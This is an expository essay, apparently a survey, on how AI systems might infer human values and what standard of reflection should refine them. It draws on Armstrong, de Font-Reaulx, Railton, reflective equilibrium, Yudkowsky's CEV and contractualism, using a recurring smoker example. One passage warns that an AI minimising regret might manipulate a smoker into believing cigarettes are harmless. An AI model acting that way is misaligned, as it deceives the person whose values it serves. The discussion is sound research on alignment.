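The regret assumption requires α to be at least 0, which rules out both explanations in which the person wanted the phone. A friend choosing the next present now knows to buy a sword. But the person may still be very bad at lying, so an assistant helping with the thank-you letter wouldn't know whether to make it more honest or less.

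At this point, observing more behaviour helps. Suppose the person can also do something to raise or lower the chance of getting the sword. If they try to get it, and say afterwards that they wanted it, they pursued at least one of their goals competently. They could still have tried to lie and failed, but that would take a planner that is rational about getting things and anti-rational about talking, which is more complicated than one that is rational about both. Simplicity therefore now favours the sensible explanation. It couldn't before, because reversing the whole planner and the whole reward function adds almost no complexity, and only the regret assumption excludes that reversal.

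Armstrong says the assumption is "kinda" correct. What people say depends on who is listening. For example, they warmly thank a formal relative for presents they dislike. Someone would have to specify when the assumption applies, and a long list of exceptions would cancel its advantage in simplicity. Armstrong suggests asking people which of their regrets are genuine and assuming their answers are right, or looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. He also warns that unless regret is balanced against other assumptions, the AI will simply minimise regret, which it might do for the smoker by convincing her that cigarettes are harmless. A commenter on *Normative assumptions regret* imagined a person with "hyperregret disorder" who regrets every choice, so we can't learn anything from their regret.

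Regretting an outcome is also different from regretting a decision. Someone who loses a sensible bet may wish they had won without thinking they were wrong to bet. Similarly, if the smoker says "I wish I weren't coughing", she hasn't said that lighting the cigarette was a mistake. Armstrong's second post, *Normative assumptions*, gives the example of a person who says they knew a decision was wrong when they made it. That kind of regret is evidence about the planner, while disappointment with the outcome is evidence only about the reward function.

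### Answers, emotions and narratives

An AI could also use everything else people say about their values, but people sometimes lie or misjudge themselves. One could train the AI to spot this using statements labelled as true or misleading. Armstrong objects that the labels are just more human answers. A person who says "I am not racist" may add that they are telling the truth, but the second claim is no better as evidence than the first. If other people do the labelling, the AI takes on their biases instead. Armstrong and Mindermann cite findings that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

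Armstrong therefore asks how people decide that something is a bias. Logic is part of the answer, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C ought to prefer A to C. But a person who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch isn't illogical, because the time of day matters. Armstrong writes that "rationality is mainly a theory about what doesn't matter", meaning that we call a change of preference a mistake only if we think its cause was irrelevant.

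He illustrates this with anchoring, the effect of random numbers on what people will pay. He imagines a version in which the seller insults or compliments the buyer instead, and another in which the whole exchange, insults included, is broadcast to the world. He bets that buyers would pay more after a compliment. Even if the price changed by the same amount every time, he would call the change a bias when a random number caused it, perfectly rational when the exchange was broadcast, and something in between when the insult was private.

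Armstrong explains these verdicts by the emotions involved and by *narratives*, the stories people tell about themselves and others. In these stories, people have a few complex emotions, such as shame or joy, rather than many small preferences. A preference for paying more after hearing a large number does not fit such a story, so we class it as a quirk that a person could lose without becoming someone else.

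This premise could support either conclusion about the smoker. Her smoking is a compulsion if she thinks of herself as a healthy person with one bad habit, but it expresses something she values if she feels most herself when smoking outside with her friends. She may well tell both stories about herself. Armstrong admits that narratives are as inconsistent and underdefined as values, and that different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently.

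A commenter under *Normative assumptions* applied the same reasoning to *money pumps*, sequences of trades in which someone with circular preferences pays at every step and ends up with what they started with. Someone who enjoyed making the trades would be paying for entertainment, though textbooks treat such trading as clear proof of irrationality. Similarly, an observer who didn't know that people enjoy coffee might think a café's regular customers were being money-pumped. We think the circular trader is making a mistake because we already have a view about what people care about.

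As a practical method, Armstrong suggests first choosing the important emotions and narratives, then training an AI to recognise them. The AI would use these categories to interpret people's answers and ask its own questions. He accepts that this still relies on human answers, but expects it to go wrong less badly than letting the AI invent its own categories.

### How people judge one another

Researchers could try to copy the way people already interpret each other instead of listing emotions and narratives by hand. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong observes that nearly everyone would say that a man who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. The angry man and the drunk people would mostly agree. Armstrong attributes this agreement to people using the same kind of mental machinery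 to assess each other, and tending to reuse on others the machinery they use on themselves. He proposes the normative assumption that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about what these really are.

This assumption excludes the degenerate explanations, since nobody who met the smoker would conclude that she wants nothing and acts by reflex. Researchers already rely on it, often without stating it. Evans and colleagues relied on it when they judged their program by whether it agreed with human subjects. Armstrong notes that researchers also choose scenarios and adjust their models until the simulated agent seems human. He doesn't object to this, as long as they recognise that they are projecting their own view of human rationality onto the agent.

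In a discussion of the proposal, Armstrong argued that the way people judge one another is part of the definition of human values, which do not exist separately in the world to be learned. A critic replied that an observer might think someone had values X but would realise after more thought that they really had values Y. An AI that learned how the observer judges people would also conclude X. To conclude Y, it would need a model of the observer's errors before it could model the errors of the person being judged.

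The critic didn't want an AI to act on a conclusion just because someone's current views implied it, since those views might rest on bad information or confused philosophy. Armstrong said he shared the fear of ruling out moral improvement. He hoped to avoid that outcome by also considering people's general ideals, such as wanting everyone to live happy, worthwhile lives, and their preferences about their own preferences.

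Armstrong's definition is convincing for the angry man, because it is hard to imagine what everyone could have missed. It is less convincing if the smoker's friends all believe that she longs to quit and she privately doesn't. Their belief would then help make it true that she wants to quit, which seems wrong. Armstrong assumes only that other people's models are informative, so the smoker's own account could outweigh theirs, but someone would have to decide by how much. A comment under *Humans interpreting humans* raises the further doubt that what people take to be their goals may only be signals to each other. Two friends may know what an outburst of anger between them means, while an outsider could take it for a tantrum, a joke or a threat to kill.

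The critic also argued that copying people's way of judging is no easier than finding their values. The same proof applies, because an observer of behaviour can't tell which parts of someone's judgement are mistakes. Armstrong agreed that the two problems are equally hard, but thought neither was impossible to solve. He saw a practical advantage in learning how people judge, because the result could be used to infer anyone's values.

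### Looking inside the brain

The impossibility proof is about inferring values from behaviour alone, so information about how people's brains produce their behaviour could distinguish two people who act identically but want different things. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with the poker player who calls with a full house, either to win her opponent's money or to please him by losing. They write out two short programs that she might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, and the other estimates it from her opponent's confidence and calls if it is below 50%. Both call on this hand, but anyone who can read the program she is running can tell whether she wants to win or lose.

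This works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and quantities in the brain have no labels. If we relabel it "chance of losing" in the first program, the program seems to describe a woman who calls when she expects to lose and is nearly always wrong about which hands will lose. This is the mirror-image explanation again, except that her mistakes are now in her beliefs.

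Armstrong would assign the labels by checking internal quantities against the world. If a quantity in her brain rises and falls with her real chance of winning, it counts as her estimate of that chance. This would exclude the relabelled program, but it assumes people's beliefs are roughly accurate in familiar situations. Researchers would also have to avoid contrived quantities, because a search through enough brain activity would find something that correlates with almost anything.

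Labels for desires are harder to assign because there is no outside fact for a desire to match. Armstrong assumes that when a person mentally compares two situations and represents one as better, that is a preference. The same critic was more optimistic about this than about any other approach to learning values, but pointed out that we would still have to decide which of these representations are the person's own. When the smoker imagines her doctor's reaction to a cigarette, her brain represents the doctor's disapproval, not her own. We would also have to decide whether reflexes express values. Armstrong thinks they don't, but that a person's attitude to her own reflexes does. He also acknowledged that reading all this from a brain was still science fiction.

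### Combining partial preferences

Armstrong built a research programme on these mental comparisons, which he calls *partial preferences*. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, by a sympathetic reader, summarises it. A partial preference is a simple judgement that A is better than B, together with the mental model the person used to make it. The method sorts these judgements into levels, with preferences about other preferences higher up. It then combines them from the top down, with each level changing how the next is combined, to produce a utility function over possible histories of the world.

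Few of a person's partial preferences are active at any one time, so Armstrong would use short hypothetical questions to find the rest. He avoids long ones because a long conversation could create the preferences it was supposed to measure. The result therefore describes the person's present values and excludes any she might form after a month's thought.

Suppose the smoker's preference for an after-dinner cigarette has a weight of 5, and her preference for protecting her health by going without has a weight of 4. On these figures alone, she should smoke. But she also wishes she didn't have the craving, and this higher-order preference lowers the first weight. If the wish is strong enough to halve that weight to 2.5, she should go without. If it lowers the weight by only a tenth, to 4.5, she should still smoke. The method therefore depends on measuring how strongly she holds each preference,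 on a scale that covers both a craving and a wish to be rid of it.

The method corrects some false beliefs. If a man wants to date someone because he wrongly expects it to make him happy and respected, Armstrong would keep his preferences for happiness and respect and steer him away from the relationship. The method does not make people morally better, so a cruel person would get a cruel utility function. Armstrong says the function is constructed rather than discovered, and that constructing it involves some arbitrary choices. He left several problems open, including how to handle preferences that refer to themselves, such as the common urge to say no when a machine tells people what they really want.

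### Values that support other values

People never get the chance to show most of their preferences. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom, which he has never had occasion to act on. He has also never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want one either, because a scorpion would threaten the cousin's health. He argues that an AI could likewise infer some of a person's values from their other values.

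In his model, the value of an outcome o is its value in itself, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes x₁, …, xₙ that the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

The impact on x is the expected value of x's happening or not if o occurs, minus the same expected value if o does not occur. This simplifies to

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(¬x)] · [P(x | o) − P(x | ¬o)],

where ¬ means "not" and P stands for the person's own beliefs. De Font-Reaulx adds that the probabilities should describe what o would cause, and not merely what tends to accompany it.

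His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 100 to her, she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, and the injection is worth −2. Being vaccinated is then worth −2 + 100 × 0.06 = 4 to her. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth −2 and she would decline it. An observer who recorded only her choice might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. Knowing that she wants to avoid flu would also let the observer predict that she would keep away from a colleague who has it.

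De Font-Reaulx argues that the usual utility function hides this structure. It can represent how much Miriam values being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values one because of the other. Statistics about other people can fill some gaps, as when Spotify predicts which new bands a listener will like. He expects such predictions to fail for highly personal situations and unprecedented events, such as new kinds of catastrophe, where an AI would most need to be right.

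The model needs some other premise to settle the direction of a few values before it can extend them to the rest. If we reverse the sign of every r, every V reverses too and the links between them stay the same, so the structure can't show whether Miriam wants to avoid flu or catch it. Different combinations of beliefs and values can also give an option the same value. Miriam would value the vaccine just as much if avoiding flu were worth 600 to her and she thought the vaccine cut her risk by only one percentage point.

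It is also uncertain how far people's values fit together in this way. De Font-Reaulx cites many neuroscience studies that explain motivation by the brain's calculations of expected value. These studies support the idea that people often value things as means to other things, but someone may go on valuing a means after it has stopped serving its end. For example, a retired man may still value getting up at six.

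De Font-Reaulx leaves open what to do about values that rest on false beliefs. His example is a person who smokes only because they think it does little harm to their health. Suppose smoking is worth 5 to this person in itself and a lung disease is worth −100. They believe that smoking raises their risk of the disease by 2 percentage points, when the true figure is 15. The model gives smoking a value of 5 − 2 = 3 using their own beliefs and 5 − 15 = −10 using accurate ones. The model can calculate both values, but we have to decide which one an AI should act on.

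### What would count against each assumption

An observation can count against a normative assumption only if we also trust another normative assumption. If the smoker tells her doctor that she regrets smoking but writes in her diary that she doesn't, the diary is a reason to discount what she told the doctor only if we assume people are more honest in diaries than with doctors. The table lists what could make each assumption doubtful for a particular person. It includes the two assumptions Shah and colleagues used when they tried to learn people's biases from data.

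| Assumption | What it provides | What would make it doubtful for a given person |
|---|---|---|
| Regret reveals what she values | Which outcome she preferred | She regrets whatever she does, or only in front of certain people |
| Her answers about her values are mostly true | Evidence about things she has never had to choose | Her answers change with the order of the questions |
| Emotions and narratives show what matters to her | A way to tell biases from preferences | She refuses to give up a supposed quirk, or tells conflicting stories |
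| Other people's models of her are informative | A ready-made error model for everyday life | Those who know her best disagree with her, or with each other |
| Her brain's comparisons of situations are her preferences | A way to separate people who behave identically | The comparison turns out to be her idea of someone else's opinion |
| Her values support one another | Values for things she has never encountered | She still wants the means after learning that it doesn't serve the end |
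| She plans in the same way on tasks where her goal is known | A planner learned from those tasks | She plans carefully at work and not at all about cigarettes |
| She is close to optimal | A reason to reject the mirror image of her values | She keeps failing at things she plainly wants |

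## Standards for what counts as reflection

Even if we correctly infer what the smoker values now, we still need a standard for what counts as reflection. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly for purposes unrelated to AI. These standards differ in what stays fixed about a person, what can change and when reflection ends, and they can lead to conflicting advice for the same person.

### The advice of a fully informed self

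People often want things only because they are misinformed. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. An obvious remedy is to ask what she would want if she knew the facts. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered defining a man's future good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him.

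In 1979, Richard Brandt turned this idea into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, without rewards, punishments or pressure from people she looks up to. The desires that survive count as rational. The smoker would go over the cancer statistics and the pleasure of her evening cigarette until doing so again made no difference. Her beliefs and desires may change, but the procedure takes as given how she responds to facts once she sees them clearly.

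What an informed person wants for herself may not suit someone less informed. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post that crazy88 co-wrote, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She should look up the times, but a fully informed version of her would already know them and have no wish to look. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed asking what the informed version would want the actual person to want. Michael Smith later defended a similar view with the example of a squash player who is furious at losing. A perfectly rational version of him would shake his opponent's hand, but the actual player would hit the man if he tried that, so the rational version would advise him to leave. Similarly, the smoker's adviser might be able to sit among smokers without temptation, but would tell the smoker to stay at home.

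On Railton's account, the adviser has full and vivid knowledge of the person and her circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Smith also requires the adviser's desires to form a coherent whole. Each account treats reflection as complete when the adviser meets its conditions, not after a set amount of time.

### Can anyone be fully informed about a life?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable because people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and living one life can make a person unable to judge another fairly. After thirty years without smoking, the smoker might no longer appreciate what her evening cigarette had meant to her. To be fair to every life, her adviser would have to live each one in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objected that remembering a life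 from a very different outlook is not much like living it, and that the process might drive the adviser mad.

He also objected that a person's outlook changes as she ages, so she has many possible advisers, and they may disagree. He added that an adviser used to perfection might judge the actual woman's life so limited that she would be better off dead.

In reply, crazy88 and a co-author suggest a parliament. An AI would simulate many versions of the smoker, starting from different ages and developing in different ways, and some of them would vote and trade votes on what she should do. No version would need amnesia, because none would have to live every life, but none could compare her own life with all the others. If most ways of developing led to madness, a random selection of versions would produce "a vote by the mad". A reader asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within one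 person when people don't accept it as the final answer to conflicts between them.

The post's main defence is that an AI needs only a reasonably accurate way to find out what is good for someone, whereas the philosophers were trying to define it. Small errors are therefore tolerable, but it is hard to tell how large the errors are without a definition.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whose own standard appears below, also replied in the comments. He thought the "better off dead" verdict came from judging the person's life as a loss compared with the adviser's, and that an adviser who evaluated outcomes consistently would not do this. He also doubted that the right judgement of a life is always the one you would make after living it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him some. He would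 prefer his possible future experiences to be judged by his current values. This excludes the addict's judgement, but it also excludes that of a version of the smoker who has quit and hardly misses it.

Norlin (1995) reviews two objections by the philosopher Connie Rosati. The first is that a person may not care what her adviser, an idealized version of herself, wants. For example, someone who freely points out her friends' faults may lack the empathy her adviser needs to understand how this makes them feel. The adviser's wishes may then give her no more reason to change than the wishes of a chocolate-obsessed version of her would give her to order chocolate pie. The second objection is that no adviser could compare very different lives from an independent standpoint. Fully appreciating a life of close attention to others takes a different personality from fully appreciating a life of resolute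 obtuseness, and an adviser who could do both would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

Norlin replies that these objections apply only if "fully informed" means knowing everything about one's options, and might not apply if it means knowing everything the person herself is capable of knowing. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) derives a related limit from Railton's definition. The informed self should not want the actual person to want something irrationally, so it can recommend only desires she could acquire rationally, given what the informed self could reliably convey to her. These limits keep the informed self close to the actual person. They also mean that if the smoker can't imagine an evening without craving, her informed self can make little use of the fact that such evenings would be pleasant.

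Rosati also argued that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, and so can't help her decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are among those motivations. The smoker's wish to be rid of her craving would then be one of the motivations her adviser starts from.

### Making judgements and principles agree

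Someone who knows all the facts may still hold conflicting convictions. *Reflective equilibrium* is a method for resolving such conflicts by adjusting one's judgements and principles until they fit together. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) credits Nelson Goodman with first proposing the method, to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls with naming it and introducing it into ethics. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, judgements are the views a person actually holds, about a single case or about morality in general, while principles are attempts to represent her outlook.

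Critics have complained that the method is too vague to be of any use. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answer them with a model that a computer can run. It represents a topic as a fixed list of sentences, together with a fixed account of which sentences follow from which. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts, and her *theory* is a set of principles from the same list. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory by

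Z = 0.35 · account + 0.55 · systematicity + 0.10 · faithfulness.

*Account* measures how closely a theory's implications match a person's commitments. *Systematicity* is higher when fewer principles yield more implications. *Faithfulness* measures how many of their original commitments the person has kept, with no penalty for adding new ones. The model alternates between finding the theory that scores best given the current commitments and finding the commitments that score best given that theory. It stops when neither step changes anything, which always happens eventually because the score never falls and the number of combinations is finite.

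The main example in the paper uses letters for sentences, but the smoker's views could have the same structure:

| Judgement | If "health comes first" | If "friends come first" |
|---|---|---|
| She should walk every day | Follows | Left open |
| She should give up cigarettes completely | Follows | Ruled out |
| She should cook dinner at home | Follows | Follows |
| She should join her friends when they go out to smoke | Ruled out | Follows |
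| She should keep her Fridays free for them | Left open | Follows |

Suppose she starts by accepting all five judgements and neither principle. The judgements are consistent, since she could stand outside with her friends without smoking, but neither principle supports them all. Two end states score equally well, one for each principle, and which one she reaches is random. If she had started by judging that she should *not* join her friends outside, only the end state with "health comes first" would be optimal, and she would drop the judgement about Fridays.

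In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe in detail, the first theory corresponds to "friends come first" plus a separate principle that she should walk every day. The model then removes the extra principle. If this raises systematicity by 0.02 and lowers account by 0.02, the score changes by 0.55 × 0.02 − 0.35 × 0.02 = +0.004. Next, the model drops the judgement about walking from her commitments. If this raises account by 0.02 and lowers faithfulness by 0.06, the score changes by 0.35 × 0.02 − 0.10 × 0.06 = +0.001. She stops believing that she should walk every day because her views are slightly tidier without that belief, even though nothing else she believes counts against it.

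With weights of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, the last change would lower the score by 0.006, and she would keep the judgement. The weights therefore matter for Brandt's objection that reflective equilibrium is too conservative because it leaves people close to where they started. Beisbart and colleagues reply that how conservative it is depends on the weight given to faithfulness. They don't settle whether the method, the topic or the person reflecting should determine the weights. If the person determines them, a third party could explain almost any change of mind as reflective equilibrium by choosing suitable weights.

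The process can also stop short of the best available state, because each step improves only the theory or only the commitments. In 500 runs from random starting points, 95% ended at a best-scoring state, as did 88% of another 500 runs with random weights. Of the runs that reached such a state, 75% in the first set and 65% in the second ended with a theory that implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

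Beisbart and colleagues also ask whether a view is justified because it belongs to a high-scoring state or because the person followed the right steps to reach it. An AI could compute the view for the smoker without her involvement if only the state matters, but she may have to take the steps herself if they matter too.

### Becoming the person one wishes to be

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humankind would want under certain improvements. Its account of how to extrapolate one person uses the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. So far this is a full-information account, since Yudkowsky identifies Fred's *volition* with what he would have asked for had he known, which is box B.

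The full standard is what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Thinking faster is close to having the larger computation budget described earlier. The clause about the people we wish we were allows our values to change. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred and makes up the justification that Steve hurts people. But Fred believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. An AI that extrapolated this hope would find that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

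The smoker's wish to be rid of her craving could work in the same way, if that wish is really hers and would survive the other improvements. Yudkowsky wants each person's wishes to determine which of her desires the extrapolation includes, and even how it proceeds. So nothing is permanently fixed, but the AI needs a starting procedure, because "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". He admits that different reasonable starting procedures might lead to different results.

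Yudkowsky uses three quantities to judge how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. A friend should extrapolate only as far as she would readily agree, and should defer to her if she has heard the argument and still disagrees. Yudkowsky allows an AI to go further, but if spread and muddle become too great, it must not guess. It should leave the question open, ask its programmers or shut down safely. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a LessWrong reference page with the same title as his essay, quotes him as saying that an AI extrapolating a single person should act only on the coherent parts of the result.

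Distance also affects how an AI may act on a conclusion. If our distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, Yudkowsky thinks an AI might be justified in stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not in filling their lives with them. By the same rule, an AI could more easily justify using a distant version of the smoker to warn her off something she would regret than to push her into an unfamiliar way of life. Later in the essay, he decides that the starting procedure need not include the rules about influence.

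In his comments on the adviser post, Yudkowsky explained that an AI might begin by building an accurate model of how the person decides, separating her basic values from her beliefs, replacing her beliefs with its own more accurate ones and running the model again. An AI can't separate values from beliefs using behaviour alone. Yudkowsky acknowledged that getting a coherent set of values out of an accurate but messy model of a person would take more than correcting her beliefs.

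### Refining values before acting

Each principle in the smoker's table rules out something she originally wanted to do, either giving up cigarettes or continuing to join her friends outside. If she examined her options more closely, she might find that she could do both. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that, under certain conditions, a person can expect to gain by examining her options and what she values about them before she chooses. Their theorem is a counterpart to I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information can't lower a decision-maker's expected utility.

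In the *Jeffrey–Bolker framework*, a version of decision theory, actions, states of the world and outcomes are all propositions. A person assigns each proposition a probability and a utility, and she can always divide it into more specific ones. According to the *averaging axiom*, if A and B can't both be true, the utility of "A or B" lies between the utilities of A and B, or equals both if they are the same. The utility of a broadly described option is therefore an average of the utilities of its more specific versions, weighted by how likely each version is if she takes the option.

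Suppose the smoker values quitting at 4 and carrying on at 5, so she carries on. She then notices that she could quit and still go outside with her friends, which is worth 7 to her, or quit and avoid them, which is worth 1. She had been treating these as equally likely, so her original value was the right average, ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4. Now that she can choose between them, she quits and still goes outside with her friends, which is worth 2 more to her than carrying on. If something outside her control determined which version she got, quitting would still be worth only 4.

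She can't know beforehand that she will discover this. London and Mohseni require her expectations to satisfy what they call the *Refinement Reflection Principle*,

U₀(A) = E[U₁(A)],

where U₀(A) is the option's value to her now and U₁(A) is its value after she has thought about it. She may expect to change her mind, but not in a direction she can already predict. For example, she might think it equally likely that the two versions will turn out to be worth 7 and 1 or 4.5 and 3.5. Both pairs average 4. The first discovery would gain her 2 and the second nothing, because she could still carry on for 5, so thinking is worth 1 to her on average.

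The theorem itself covers dividing the option that currently looks best, which would be quitting if carrying on were worth only 3. If the two versions turn out to be worth u₁ and u₂, and p is the probability of the first, then

max(u₁, u₂) ≥ p·u₁ + (1 − p)·u₂,

because the better of two things is at least as good as their average. The two sides are equal only if u₁ = u₂. London and Mohseni assume that she is genuinely uncertain about what she will find, in a way that gives exact ties a probability of zero. By the reflection principle, the expected value of the right-hand side is what the option is worth to her now. She will get at least the left-hand side after thinking, so she expects a strict gain.

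If thinking takes time and effort, a person should continue only while the expected gain from the next round outweighs them. If successive rounds have expected gains of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the time and effort for each round count as a loss of 0.25, the person should stop after three rounds.

Refinement can also help when she has no rate for trading one value against another, as in the case Benavoli and colleagues describe. Suppose carrying on scores 2 for health and 8 for friendship. Quitting scores 8 for health, and its friendship score is 8 if she still joins her friends and 1 if she avoids them. Quitting while still joining them is at least as good as every alternative on both values, so she can choose it without deciding how much friendship a year of health is worth. London and Mohseni prove that she has some chance of discovering such an option if she thinks the discovery is possible.

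They exclude *transformative experiences*, which do more than make a person's existing commitments more precise. Several months without cigarettes might be one if they changed what she enjoys. The theorem also measures her gain by the values she has after refining them, and assumes that, before reflecting, she expects those values to be right on average. If she knows that long thought usually ends with her finding excuses to smoke, her expectations violate the reflection principle and the guarantee no longer holds. If she makes excuses without knowing it, her expectations may satisfy the principle, and thinking may still mislead her. The theorem therefore gives her a reason to reflect when she trusts her reflection, but an observer can't use it to determine whether that trust is justified.

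### Moral rules as approximations to an agreement

London and Mohseni extend their results to bargaining, with the example of an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. On reflection, the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they no longer need to compete. Such an ideal agreement could also serve as a standard for judging moral rules. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from *contractualism*, which holds that people with different values should act on terms they would all accept under ideal bargaining conditions. Nobody has time to work out such terms for every decision, so people use quicker methods, including rules. On this view, a moral rule approximates an ideal agreement and is wrong wherever it differs from that agreement.

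People rely on rules because they have limited time and computation, and the agreement they would ideally reach provides a standard for correcting those rules. For example, a town bans noise after 10 p.m. On most nights, the rule roughly matches what the neighbours would agree to. But if every affected neighbour has been invited to a New Year's Eve party and is happy for it to go on late, enforcing the rule that night would defeat its purpose.

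One way to make this exact is to measure the mutual benefit of an arrangement x by multiplying each person's gain over what they would have without cooperating. A decision-maker should then choose the method m that maximises

E[Δu₁(xₘ) × … × Δu_N(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)],

where xₘ is the arrangement the method leads to, Δuᵢ is person i's gain and C is the cost of using the method. Suppose a host and one neighbour each gain 3 from following the noise rule on an ordinary night, and applying the rule costs 1. The net benefit is 3 × 3 − 1 = 8. Simulating a negotiation costs 6 and leads to the same arrangement, for a net benefit of 3. On New Year's Eve, the rule gives the host 1 and the neighbour 3, or 2 after costs. A simulated negotiation lets the party continue, with gains of 5 and 4, for a net benefit of 14.

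The formula's technical weakness is that how much thinking appears worthwhile depends on the arbitrary scale used to measure utility. Doubling that scale for both people doesn't change which arrangement has the largest product, but it quadruples the product while the penalty for thinking stays the same, so more thinking appears worthwhile.

Levine and colleagues tested four language models on 120 easy cases, where the rule and the simulated negotiation agree, and 120 hard ones, where they conflict. In one hard case, an AI agent must decide whether to open a protected file when it can't reach a research collaborator to ask. Models instructed to follow rules did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Simulating a negotiation gave almost perfect results on both, but used the most text. Models that first chose between the two methods came in between, mostly using rules for easy cases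 and negotiation more often for hard ones. The researchers had set the correct answers by asking what an ideal negotiation would produce, so the experiment shows that models can apply this standard but doesn't show that the standard is right.

The standard also concerns what several people owe each other, and takes each person's interests as given. The rules may change, and the process stops when finding a better agreement would take more effort than it is worth. If the smoker's values are in doubt, we need another standard before she can bargain. Some people would also reject the ideal, for example because they think a religious duty binds people regardless of what anyone would agree to. Levine and colleagues accept that their approach may not suit such views.

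### A promise to stop smoking

Suppose the smoker has promised her daughter, who lives abroad, that she will stop. In return, her daughter calls every Sunday. The smoker still secretly smokes a pack a day, and her daughter will never find out. What should she do?

A fully informed adviser considers only what is good for the smoker. Suppose that, even with vivid knowledge of the health risks and of life without cigarettes, she would prefer to smoke and would be only slightly bothered by deceiving her daughter. Her adviser would then want her to carry on and enjoy the calls.

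Reflective equilibrium could lead her to stop. She thinks that her daughter should keep promises, that a friend who broke one treated her badly, and that she should repay a loan as she promised. She also thinks that what she does to her lungs is her own business. The principle "keep your promises" accounts for the first three judgements and conflicts with the fourth in this case. If systematicity has a high weight and faithfulness a low one, she gives up the fourth.

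A contractualist would ask what the two women would agree to if both knew everything. Suppose their gains, compared with having no agreement and no calls, are as follows:

| Arrangement, with weekly calls | Smoker's gain | Daughter's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| She smokes as she does now | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| She smokes only on Fridays with her friends | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| She stops completely | 1 | 6 | 6 |

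The best agreement is for her to smoke only on Fridays. Keeping promises is usually a good approximation to what people would agree to, but keeping this one would hold her to terms that two fully informed people would have improved on. She could also phone her daughter and propose the new terms instead of imagining the reply.

The three verdicts differ because each standard treats the promise differently. The adviser counts it only as far as breaking it would bother the smoker. In reflective equilibrium, its weight depends on which other promises she thinks people should keep. The contractualist treats it as a provisional version of an agreement. The verdicts could converge under different assumptions. For instance, if full information made the deception unbearable to her, the adviser might also want her to stop.

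Under Yudkowsky's standard, we would give weight to any wish she has to be a more honest person, and we would also ask how she wants to be extrapolated. Her answer could not settle the standard by itself, because she might give one answer on a Sunday, just after her daughter has rung, and another on a Friday evening outside with her friends. We would then need a standard of reflection to decide which answer to use.

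## What people change when they are asked to reconsider

Economists have directly tested a small part of reflection by showing people that some of their choices break a rule of rational choice, then asking whether they want to change anything. If a person changes a choice, the original looks like a mistake by her own standards. If she keeps it, an error model that corrects it may remove something she values.

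### The Allais choices

Most of these experiments use lotteries like those the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. You draw one of 100 numbered tickets. First you choose between options A and B, then between C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
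| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A and D. No utility function fits both choices. If u(x) is the utility of x million dollars, choosing A over B implies

0.11·u(1) > 0.01·u(0) + 0.10·u(5),

after we subtract the 0.89·u(1) that both options share. Choosing D over C implies the opposite inequality.

Under Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*, people should ignore any tickets that pay the same whichever option they choose. Without tickets 12–100, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Savage broke the principle when Allais put such a problem to him in Paris in 1952. He later reversed one of his preferences and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais did not think it was an error, because he considered it reasonable to accept lower expected winnings in exchange for certainty, which A offers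 and C does not.

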